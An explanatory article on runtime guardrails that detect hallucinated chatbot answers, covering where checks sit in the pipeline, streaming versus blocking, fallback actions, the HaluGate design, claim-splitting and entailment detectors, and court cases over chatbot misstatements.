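# Runtime guardrails that catch hallucinated chatbot answers, and how they differ from prompt instructions

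## What is a hallucinated answer, and where does a guardrail sit?

Chatbots that run on large language models sometimes give false answers in the same fluent tone as true ones. A hallucination is a statement that the chatbot presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the material behind the answer. A company that puts a chatbot in front of customers has two main ways to keep hallucinations from reaching them. It can add prompt rules, which are instructions such as "answer only from the documents" or "say you do not know", to the text that the model receives. Or it can install a runtime guardrail, which is software outside the model that checks each live answer and can pass, block, rewrite or label it before the user sees it. A prompt rule takes only a sentence or two, while a guardrail adds computation and some delay to every answer. Much of the published evidence on how well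 guardrails work comes from the companies that sell them.

### One message through the pipeline

In an invented example, a customer of a household-goods shop opens the support chat on 20 April, uploads a photo of a kettle receipt dated 3 March, and asks about a refund. The shop's returns policy allows 30 days.

Before the model answers, the shop's software builds one long input. The system prompt comes first and holds the operator's standing instructions: the chatbot's name and tone, the subjects it may discuss, and any prompt rules. A search step then finds passages in the shop's documents related to the question, here the returns policy, and adds them to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The source text is these passages plus any database results or tool outputs that the answer should follow. The customer's message and photograph complete the input,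 so the model has to be multimodal, meaning it accepts images as well as text. The model generates an answer piece by piece, and the software displays it on the customer's screen: "Yes, your toaster can be returned within 60 days."

A prompt rule acts early in this chain, as part of what the model reads. It makes some answers more likely than others but doesn't block an answer that breaks the rule. A runtime guardrail checks the answer after the model has written it and before the user receives it. A component called a detector scores all or part of the answer for hallucination, and the rest of the guardrail releases, holds or changes the answer based on that score.

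The kettle reply contains two separate errors. "60 days" contradicts the policy, and "toaster" contradicts the photograph. The first error also makes the "yes" wrong, because 20 April is 48 days after the purchase, which is inside a 60-day window but outside a 30-day one. A detector that receives the answer and the policy, but not the photograph, could flag "60 days" but could not detect that "toaster" is wrong.

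Filters for harmful content often run at the same point in the pipeline, but they classify text by type, such as threats, sexual material or instructions for making a weapon. A hallucination guardrail usually has to compare the answer with something else. For example, the phrase "within 60 days" is harmless, and it is wrong only if the policy's actual limit is different, such as 30 days.

### Unfaithful answers and untrue answers

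*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes two overlapping ways that researchers classify hallucinations. One is by the standard the answer fails, which is either faithfulness (adherence to the input) or factuality (correctness about the world). The other is by what the answer conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Cossio's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019.

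Groundedness is the more useful term for guardrails. It means the degree to which the source text supports an answer, whether or not that text is true. An answer can lack support without contradicting anything. If the shop's chatbot had added that refunds arrive within five working days, and the policy gave no timeframe, the statement would be ungrounded even if it happened to be right.

An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 in January but left the old page in the search index. The retrieval step fetches the old page, and the chatbot tells the customer the return period is 60 days. A detector that compares the answer with the retrieved page will pass it, as it should, because the two match. The error is in the shop's documents, so neither a stricter prompt rule nor a better groundedness detector will fix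 it.

Cossio discusses at length a formal argument, from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that even a very good model would still need guardrails. In this argument, the truth is a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input, and a model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with that function on at least one input. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation, to construct a truth function that differs somewhere from each successive state of the model. So for any computable model, there is some truth function that the model gets wrong on at least one input or, in a stronger version of the result, on infinitely many. Cossio concludes that hallucination cannot be eliminated by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and that external safeguards are essential.

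The theorem is weak support for that conclusion. Its proof constructs a function that the model fails to match, but it doesn't establish how often the model errs, so the theorem is compatible with a model that errs once in a billion questions. The proof also counts abstaining, or answering "I don't know", as a mismatch, because it allows only one correct output per input. A model plus a guardrail is also a computable program, so the same proof covers the pair unless the guardrail brings in information about the truth that the model lacked. Measured error rates are a better argument for checking answers.

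### How often models hallucinate

In the most recent frontier results, dated 7 November 2026, Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026).

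According to a commenter on the forum Hacker News, that percentage covers only the questions that a model fails to get right, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. It is not the share of all answers that are false. If two models each answer 50 questions out of 100 correctly, one with a rate of 4.2% gives about two wrong answers and abstains on the other 48, while one with a rate of 94% gives 47 wrong answers and abstains on three. On this reading, Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions in the test, since it got at least 45% of them right.

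The 94% is a real score, which the same commenter attributed in June 2026 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model. The commenter also listed 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% and 36% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and 28% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. A forum comment is a weak source for exact numbers, and the test may have changed between June and November. Still, the spread is far too wide to be explained by rounding, and the models with the worst scores were not weak. How often a model hallucinates on this test depends heavily on how readily it abstains, which is different from how much it knows.

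AA-Omniscience also measures only factuality, because the model answers from memory. The shop's chatbot is given the policy, so the main concern is unfaithfulness to that text. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a public leaderboard that measures this by scoring how consistent models' summaries are with the source documents. It replaced the original test with a larger and harder one around the time of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

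Neither test measures the base rate, the figure an operator most needs. This is the share of a particular chatbot's answers that contain a hallucination before any check. It depends on the customers' questions, the state of the documents and the quality of the search step, so the operator has to measure it on its own traffic. Evidence from actual use tends to consist of counts of known failures, without the total needed to calculate a rate. For example, Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of these cases, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

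### Who pays for a false answer

The best-known case about a company's own chatbot involves Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. The answer linked to a page on the same website, but the policy on that page did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not issue the refund.

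In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

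People often cite Moffatt as a case of a hallucinating language model, but it may not be one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted system with an outdated script could have produced the same sentence. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on which kind of system it was. A groundedness check is well suited to this kind of error, because the chatbot's answer linked to the page that contradicted it.

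Courts since then have reached different conclusions. In China, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang produced evidence of the error, the chatbot offered compensation and suggested a lawsuit at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reported that the court ruled that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The claim failed in January 2026, and neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the resulting approach as fault-based, with strict treatment of illegal content and a pragmatic view of accuracy. Liang's case differs from Air Canada's, though, because it concerned a general-purpose chatbot's claim about another institution, whereas Air Canada's chatbot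 had misstated the airline's own terms.

German courts disagree about AI answers in search engines. On 28 May 2026 the regional court LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable for false statements about a company in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, because it regarded them as Google's own content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups this ruling with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees convergence, but leaves out a Berlin ruling issued four days after Munich's. The Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search answers, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the two rulings and highlights a less noticed part of the Munich judgment: once someone complains, the provider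 may have to verify whether the underlying source material supports the AI's statement, which is a groundedness check done after publication.

The law is more settled for a company's chatbot on its own website, at least outside the United States. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses Moffatt alongside a judgment of 12 May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, whose facts are especially relevant to guardrails. The paper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026, although a 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

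Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were. When asked two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist in German medicine. Neither man had completed any specialist training. The company's documents could not explain the error, because both sides agreed that the web texts and FAQs in the chatbot's database contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications.

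The full judgment, published online by the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes how Aesthetify fixed its chatbot. After the association's warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, then added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", the German for a medical specialist. It also added a very simple runtime guardrail, a keyword filter placed after the model that suppressed the same word in its answers. The false titles stopped, but nobody had reason to test which of the two measures stopped them.

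Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot operated autonomously and that its errors were unforeseeable. The judges replied that Aesthetify evidently had control over the chatbot, because it had fixed it so easily. They said it could reasonably have made the same changes before launch, since prospective patients were bound to ask about qualifications. They also rejected the defence that customers know chatbots make mistakes. In their view, many people trust a machine's answer more because they think machines err less than humans do. The court barred Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It left open whether a leading question from the user would change the result, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

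The keyword filter is a crude guardrail because it matches a word without checking the claim. Aesthetify had at some point advertised that other doctors on its staff, some of whom have since left, did hold specialist titles. Such a filter would block a true answer about those doctors as well as a false one about the directors. It would also let through an invented price or opening time, because neither contains the word "Facharzt".

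## How is an answer held back before the user sees it?

To stop a hallucinated reply such as "Yes, your toaster can be returned within 60 days", the shop's software must give the detector both the reply and the returns policy, and keep the reply off the customer's screen until the detector has finished. Some guardrail products don't hold the reply back unless the operator changes a setting.

### Where to install the check

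An operator can put the check in the chatbot's own application code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service hosts models for other companies, offers a check that can be used this way. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, a developer can call it anywhere in a program without calling a model. The application already has the customer's question, the passages from the search step and the finished answer, so it can send all three to the check. But developers have to add the call to every route by which an answer reaches a customer, because answers sent by a route they miss will go out unchecked.

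A company with many chatbots may prefer a gateway, a proxy server that carries all traffic between its applications and its models. A guardrail installed on the gateway covers every application behind it. Kong, a gateway vendor, has a plug-in that forwards text to AWS's guardrails. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the plug-in inspects only the user's input by default, so it doesn't check answers unless the operator changes that setting.

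The check can also run inside the service that hosts the model. On Bedrock, a developer names a guardrail in the request to the model, and the service applies it to the answer. This takes little code, but it covers only the models on that service.

Wherever the check runs, it needs the question, the source text and the answer. The answer comes last, so the guardrail has to keep the question and source text until the answer is ready. Bedrock's hallucination detector requires all three inputs, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. It uses the question because a response can match the source text without answering the question. In AWS's example, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the chatbot replies that London is the capital of the UK. The source text supports that statement, so only the detector's separate relevance score is low.

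According to the same AWS page, the check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 5,000 of answer and 1,000 of question. A long customer complaint can exceed the question limit. The default version, which AWS calls the Classic tier, does not support conversational use, so a chatbot operator has to select the Standard tier. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source text does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing.

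Finding the source text is harder for a gateway than for application code. By the time a request reaches the gateway, the returns policy may be one stretch of text inside a long prompt. Bedrock has the same problem when the check is part of the model call, so AWS has developers tag the question and the source text. Without these tags, a detector might compare the answer with the entire prompt, including the customer's message. If the customer had typed "your site says 60 days", the detector would then count that as support for the chatbot's wrong answer.

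### Whole answers, checked chunks and unchecked streams

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. Streaming makes a chatbot feel quick, but it conflicts with checking, because a detector can't judge a claim until the model has finished writing it. Products resolve this conflict in three ways.

The safest method is to hold back the whole answer until it has been checked. The model writes its answer into a buffer, the detector scores it, and the software releases either the answer or a replacement, so the user sees no part of a flagged answer. OpenAI's guardrail library works this way by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, does too unless the developer turns on streaming, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*.

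Holding back an answer until it has been checked makes the user wait longer. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a timing test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The streaming runs used a setting that sends text before checking it, so the test compares the safest arrangement with the least safe one. Most of the three-second difference is probably the time the model needs to finish writing, since the check can be fast.

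*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail Uber runs that holds every answer until a check is complete. It checks whether requests and answers stay within a chatbot's scope and policies, so its accuracy doesn't show how well hallucinations can be detected, but its time limit is relevant. The team wanted a result in under 100 milliseconds (ms). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet that limit consistently over the network, so Uber hosts its own, with a median delay of 95 ms. A smaller model was faster, at 81 ms, but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests in tests, compared with 99% to 100% for the chosen model.

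Chunked delivery shortens the wait by checking and releasing the answer in parts. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails does this. With the setting `stream_first` switched off, the software collects 200 tokens, checks them, and sends them to the user only if they pass. It then collects tokens 201 to 400 and checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that the detector can follow a sentence across the boundary. If a chunk fails, the user sees an error message after the earlier chunks instead of the failed one, and the stream ends. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same principle in Bedrock's synchronous mode, the default for streamed answers.

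A profanity filter can work on chunks of a few words, but a hallucination detector may need a paragraph. Suppose one chunk of the shop's answer ends with "the limit was 60 days" and the next begins "until January, and is now 30". The full answer is correct, but the first chunk alone appears to contradict the policy, and a guardrail that blocks it never checks the second. NVIDIA therefore recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for hallucination checks and says that using 128-token chunks reduces the delay but may miss problems that cross the boundary between chunks.

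Guardrails AI, a company that makes an open-source guardrail library, tried to avoid the boundary problem by rechecking the entire answer each time a new chunk arrived. For a ten-chunk answer, the detector then has to process the equivalent of 55 chunks. Chen (2024), in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures*, describes the replacement, in which each check specifies how much text it needs (a sentence, a paragraph or the full answer) and waits until that much has arrived. A hallucination check that needs the full answer therefore still holds back all of it until it is complete. NeMo's chunked mode would also hold back short answers in full, such as the kettle reply, whose nine words are far fewer than 200 tokens.

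Bedrock's relevance score has another weakness when answers are streamed. Bedrock scores each chunk separately and treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is relevant. It therefore can't classify an answer as irrelevant until it has scored the last chunk, and by then the user may have received the whole answer.

The fastest method sends text to the user immediately and checks it at the same time. In Amazon Bedrock's asynchronous mode, chunks go to the user as soon as they are available, and the service blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a similar mode and uses it by default when a developer turns on streaming, whereas Bedrock checks text before sending it unless the developer chooses otherwise. With NVIDIA's default, a user can read about 200 tokens of a bad answer before the check on them begins, which is enough for the entire kettle reply.

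Portkey, another gateway company, checks even later. Its *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes how the gateway streams the full answer, then checks the complete text and sends the verdict as one extra message. The gateway takes no action when a streamed answer fails, so the application has to respond.

Once the user has read part of an answer, the application can only correct it. NVIDIA leaves this to the developer and warns that the objectionable text may already have been sent. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), recommends designing the chat window to remove the offending words and show the user that it has done so, instead of just cutting the connection. This is better for hallucinations because a customer who reads an incorrect "60 days" before the chat breaks off may well act on that number.

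### Spoken answers

A voice chatbot cannot take back a sentence once it is spoken, but models usually produce a transcript faster than a synthetic voice can speak it. This gives voice chatbots an advantage over text chatbots, because a guardrail can check the words before they are spoken. In OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents, guardrails check the transcript every 100 characters and once more at the end. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, this often cuts off a bad answer before the user hears it.

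How often a check stops a false claim before the user hears it depends on the length of the answer and the speed of the check. The kettle reply has 49 characters, so the only check comes when its transcript is complete. At about 150 words a minute, the voice reaches "60" a little under three seconds after it starts. A detector that takes a tenth of a second would probably stop the false number in time, but one that takes several seconds would not. The word "toaster" comes less than a second in, which leaves less time for a check.

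ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, lets operators choose between streaming and blocking modes. In streaming mode, the voice may start before a guardrail reacts, so the caller may hear a little audio, often under half a second, before the call ends. In blocking mode, the agent stays silent until the check is complete, which typically adds 200 to 500 ms. ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* recommends streaming mode for voice and blocking mode for text. The product is in alpha, and its custom guardrails use a small language model to judge each reply against a written rule such as "no financial advice". Comparing a reply with source text is a different task and may take longer.

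Uniphore, which sells voice agents to businesses, does discuss factual checks. In *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, it estimates that holding the full answer adds one to three seconds before the caller hears anything. This figure probably includes the time the model takes to finish writing, which may explain why it is so much higher than ElevenLabs'. Uniphore calls streamed output the hardest problem in the design and describes two ways to check it without holding the full answer. One checks a sliding window of recent tokens, but it can miss errors that cross the window's edge, and it sends many requests to the checking service. The other scores each token as the model produces it, which is fast but much less accurate because a single token carries little context.

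A voice agent's audio can differ from its generated text, so a check on the transcript may not cover what the user hears. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* lists a separate "supervisor" that looks for mismatches between the two. The supervisor can hold the reply until its check finishes, or run while the agent speaks.

### What to send instead

When the detector flags an answer, the simplest substitute the guardrail can send is a fixed message. Bedrock replaces a blocked answer with text the operator wrote in advance, and Google Cloud calls the same option "Say exactly". A fixed message can't contain a new hallucination, and the shop's could link to the returns page. However, it doesn't answer the customer's question, and if the detector flags a correct answer by mistake, the customer loses that answer.

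ElevenLabs is harsher by default and ends the call. The operator can find the reason in the logs, but the caller only hears the line drop. This may be reasonable when someone is manipulating a banking agent, but it is a poor response when an answer about kettles might be wrong.

A guardrail can also make the model try again. ElevenLabs allows this only in blocking mode. The software removes the flagged reply, adds an instruction that can include the reason for the flag, and has the model write a new reply. It does this up to three times before ending the call, and the operator pays for every extra reply and check. Portkey's sample code instead sends the question to a different model.

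Retrying makes sense when the model has made an error it is unlikely to repeat, but it can backfire when the model lacks the information to answer. Suppose a detector catches 60% of wrong answers, and the search step has found nothing useful, so every attempt is wrong. If the guardrail blocks flagged answers without retrying, 40% of the wrong answers reach the customer. With up to three retries, the model has four chances to produce a wrong answer that the detector misses, and if the misses are independent, the share rises to 87%. Attempts at the same question tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be between 40% and 87%. An operator who allows retries should measure errors in the answers customers receive.

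Rewriting changes only the flagged part of an answer, which can leave other errors in place because its claims often depend on one another. If a chatbot told a customer "Yes, your toaster can be returned within 60 days" and a guardrail changed "60 days" to "30 days", the "yes" would still be wrong because the purchase was 48 days ago. A rewriter has to work through the question again, and its output needs its own check.

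A warning labels the answer without removing it, so customers still get a correct answer if the guardrail flags it by mistake. It may not protect the operator, since neither the Air Canada tribunal nor the court in Hamm expected customers to doubt a chatbot's answer. A warning attached to the doubtful claim might protect the operator better than a general notice under the chat window.

The remaining option is to transfer the user to a person. Uniphore recommends regenerating the answer with a description of the error and, after a set number of failures, passing the caller to a human agent. ElevenLabs also supports a transfer, but its guardrail does this by inserting an instruction that the model "MUST transfer the call to a human operator", and the model then has to use the transfer tool. The model also has to follow an instruction to speak the standard apology. In ElevenLabs' case, then,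 the step after a blocked reply depends on a prompt instruction, which the model may not follow.

Operators can also run a detector without letting it change any answers. The agentgateway software rejects flagged text by default, but its audit mode records the verdict and forwards the answer unchanged. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail first ran in such a "shadow mode" on live traffic, where the team found legitimate requests that its rules had not covered. A few weeks in this mode would show the shop how many correct answers the guardrail would have blocked.

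### When the checker itself fails

A detector can crash, time out or lose its connection. The operator has to decide in advance whether the chatbot then delivers its answers unchecked (failing open) or withholds them (failing closed). Failing open keeps the service running but removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing, while failing closed means that users get no answers until the detector works again.

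Developers can accidentally let answers through without using the guardrail's verdict. Portkey publishes a sample function that reads the verdict and treats a missing one as a pass. Portkey's gateway also leaves the verdict out of streamed answers unless the developer changes a compatibility setting. A developer who copies the function and overlooks the setting would pass every streamed answer, including those that failed the guardrail's checks.

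Harmful-content filters raise the same issue. Microsoft advises developers using its Azure OpenAI service to check that the filter's result contains no error object. An answer can apparently arrive even when its filter has failed, so an application that looks only for the word "filtered" would treat that answer as approved.

Whether to send an unchecked reply depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The shop could send an unchecked reply about opening hours but withhold one about refunds, showing a fixed message with a link to the policy instead. It should also set a short time limit on the check, because a checker that hangs keeps the customer waiting. And it should count checker failures separately from passes, or a broken checker will look like a run of correct answers.

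### HaluGate from end to end

HaluGate combines most of these choices in one published design. It is part of Semantic Router, a layer between applications and models from the open-source vLLM project. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* introduced HaluGate in December 2025. In a sample configuration from Semantic Router, the router runs as a separate process behind a gateway, which buffers the complete answer before passing it to the router.

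In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a landmark database, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. The model then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

Before the model answers, HaluGate uses a small classifier to decide whether the request calls for facts, so that requests for poems, code and opinions can skip the check. The classifier takes about 12 ms and reached 96.4% accuracy on vLLM's validation data. If it mistakes a factual question for a creative one, the answer goes out unchecked and unlabeled. vLLM estimates that about 35% of requests are non-factual and that skipping them brings an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%. If those requests took as long to check as the others, the saving could not exceed 35%, and vLLM does not explain the larger number.

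For a factual request, the router stores the question and the database result until the answer arrives. A second model then labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported by that result, and HaluGate joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment model compares each span with the database result. HaluGate drops the flag if the result supports the span, assigns a severity of 2 if the result neither supports nor contradicts it, and assigns a 4 if the result contradicts it. Both errors about the tower get a 4.

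A request can take three paths through the system:

| Request | Added delay | What HaluGate does |
|---|---|---|
| Not factual | about 12 ms | Passes the answer through |
| Factual, but no tool results | about 12 ms | Labels the answer as unverified |
| Factual, with tool results | 76 to 162 ms | Runs both detection steps, then takes the operator's chosen action |

The operator chooses among four actions for a flagged answer. The "header" action adds a warning to the metadata sent with the answer, "body" puts the warning in the answer's text, "block" returns an error instead of the answer, and "none" only writes to the log.

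The delay figures come from vLLM's own measurements. The 76 ms is the sum of the components' median delays, and the 162 ms is the sum of their 99th-percentile delays, which probably overstates the delay on all but the slowest requests. Both figures seem to assume short source texts. In the same post, the token detector alone takes about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of source text and about 365 ms for 16,000. That is still faster than using GPT-4 as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to assess the answer), which vLLM estimates would take two to five seconds and cost one to three US cents per request.

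vLLM calls the added delay negligible, because a model typically takes five to 30 seconds to write an answer. That is fair for a chatbot that already waits for complete answers. A chatbot that streams would have to give up streaming to let HaluGate block anything, and its users would then wait for nearly the full writing time before they saw a word.

Accuracy is a bigger limitation than speed. On its own, the token detector reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59%. According to vLLM, it missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false alarms. The entailment step is meant to remove false alarms, but it examines only the spans that the detector has flagged, so it cannot recover any that the detector missed. vLLM gives no F1 for the two steps together, but on the same data the full pipeline would also miss nearly half of the hallucinations.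 The post's closing promise that "HaluGate will catch it before your users do" is therefore much too strong.

HaluGate also cannot check an answer that has no tool result or document behind it. If the model says from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, there is nothing to compare the date with, and the most the system can do is label the answer as unverified. (vLLM calls errors against the supplied text "extrinsic" and errors from memory "intrinsic", the reverse of Cossio's usage.)

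When HaluGate detects an error, it holds the answer back only if the operator has selected the "block" action. Every example configuration in vLLM's post instead uses "header", which puts a warning in the response's metadata and which vLLM Semantic Router recommends for development and monitoring. Chat windows do not normally display this metadata, so the user would still read that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1950 unless the application's developer had written code to act on the warning. A later example from vLLM Semantic Router annotates flagged answers but does not block them.

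## How does a detector check an answer against source text?

A detector has to find the places where an answer departs from its source text. Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "Customers may return goods within 30 days of purchase", and the chatbot writes "Yes, your toaster can be returned within 60 days." Small classifiers check for a mismatch like this in about a second or less, while LLM judges and systems that translate the policy into formal logic often take much longer. The methods also make different kinds of mistakes.

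### Splitting the answer into claims

The one-sentence kettle reply makes three claims: the item is a toaster, the return period is 60 days, and this customer can still return the item. Many detectors split an answer into claims like these and check each one separately. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which describes a detector called HallDetect, explains that when a detector scores a whole answer at once, the correct statements around a hallucination obscure it.

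A language model usually splits the answer into a list of short statements. If its input also includes the policy, it may correct the chatbot's error and write "the return period is 30 days". The detector would then approve a claim that the chatbot never made. HallDetect therefore prompts the model to copy claims word for word, and the method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps the source text out of the splitting model's input.

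Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "It can be returned within 60 days" is hard to check until someone replaces "it" with the product. *DecMetrics* (2025) discusses this repair, called decontextualisation, along with a filter for text that contains nothing to check, such as hypothetical examples. Some sentences have two plausible readings, and a splitting method called Claimify detects when the context can't settle which is right. In tests reported in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the original text supported 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted, so splitting need not add many errors.

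Pieces that are too small can lose context. If a chatbot writes "you get a full refund if the kettle is unused" and the splitter produces "you get a full refund", the detector will flag a promise that the chatbot didn't make. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites evidence that aggressive splitting causes this problem, and addresses it by scoring the evidence again against the full claim. Pieces that are too large cause the opposite error. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model often treated a statement with several parts as one unit and approved it when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

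Splitting claims also makes checking slower. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that each claim in its datasets typically broke down into two to four smaller facts, which multiplied the time and cost of checking by the same factor and improved accuracy only "to a certain extent". *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when the detector has evidence matched to each piece and judges the pieces reliably, but otherwise it can make no difference or make results worse. A chatbot that mostly gives one-sentence replies may gain little from splitting.

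### Turning several scores into one decision

Suppose the chatbot gives a longer reply with four claims, and the detector gives each a support score between 0 and 1:

| Claim | Support score |
|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns by post | 0.97 |
| Return postage is free | 0.95 |
| The customer needs the receipt | 0.93 |
| The return period is 60 days | 0.15 |

The guardrail holds back any answer that scores below 0.70. The four scores average 0.75, so a guardrail that uses the average releases the answer, while one that uses the lowest score, 0.15, holds it back. With averaging, padding an answer with true statements also raises its score, even when the answer contains a false one.

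Most of the methods here, including *Retromorphic Testing*, therefore flag a whole answer if even one claim is unfaithful to the source. The drawback is that answers with more claims are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has about a 40% chance of being flagged. An operator who scores each answer by its lowest-scoring claim should therefore choose the threshold by testing whole answers of realistic length.

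### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. With the policy sentence as the premise and "The return period is 60 days" as the hypothesis, a good model gives most of the probability to "contradicts". For an invented detail such as "Refunds arrive within five working days", it should give the highest probability to "leaves open", because the policy doesn't mention when refunds arrive.

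*Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) treats both of those labels as hallucinations. That rule catches invented details but also flags valid inferences. If the chatbot had correctly replied "It is too late to return your kettle", the policy alone would neither confirm nor contradict the statement, because it contains neither the purchase date nor today's date. The shop can reduce these false alarms by adding both dates to the source text. It can also use HaluGate's severity levels to block only contradictions and attach a warning to other flagged statements.

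Long documents are harder to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* that most datasets for training entailment models pair texts of only one or two sentences. A returns policy may run to several pages, so a common solution is to cut the document into chunks and compare the claim with each. *Retromorphic Testing* uses overlapping chunks, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one, and the claim passes this stage if any chunk supports it.

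That rule can fail when an exception is far from the policy term it limits. Suppose page two of the policy allows returns within 60 days and page nine restricts this to furniture. The chunk from page two supports "60 days", so the claim about the kettle passes. *Retromorphic Testing* adds a global stage after the chunk-by-chunk one. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim locally but no longer supports it once the omitted conditions are considered, but its method does not solve the problem.

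### Classifiers that label each word

A token classifier reads the source text, the question and the answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes an open classifier that accepts up to 4,096 tokens of combined input, roughly 3,000 words, and flags tokens that score above 0.5. In the kettle reply, it should give "60" a high probability and most of the other words a low one. The application can then highlight the number, which is more useful to a customer or support agent than a verdict on the whole reply.

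This kind of classifier can easily miss the "Yes", because catching it requires connecting the purchase date and the policy's limit to a word that looks harmless. Omissions are also hard to catch. If the policy requires a receipt and the reply doesn't mention it, the reply contains no word for the classifier to label.

Small classifiers are cheap to run. *Luna* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several commercial tools while cutting cost by 97% and delay by 91%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the accuracy result is weak evidence of how the detector compares with current LLM judges, though a small classifier should still cost less than any of them. *HAD* (2026) describes newer models, trained on about 90,000 synthetic examples, that detect a hallucination, mark it and write a correction in one pass.

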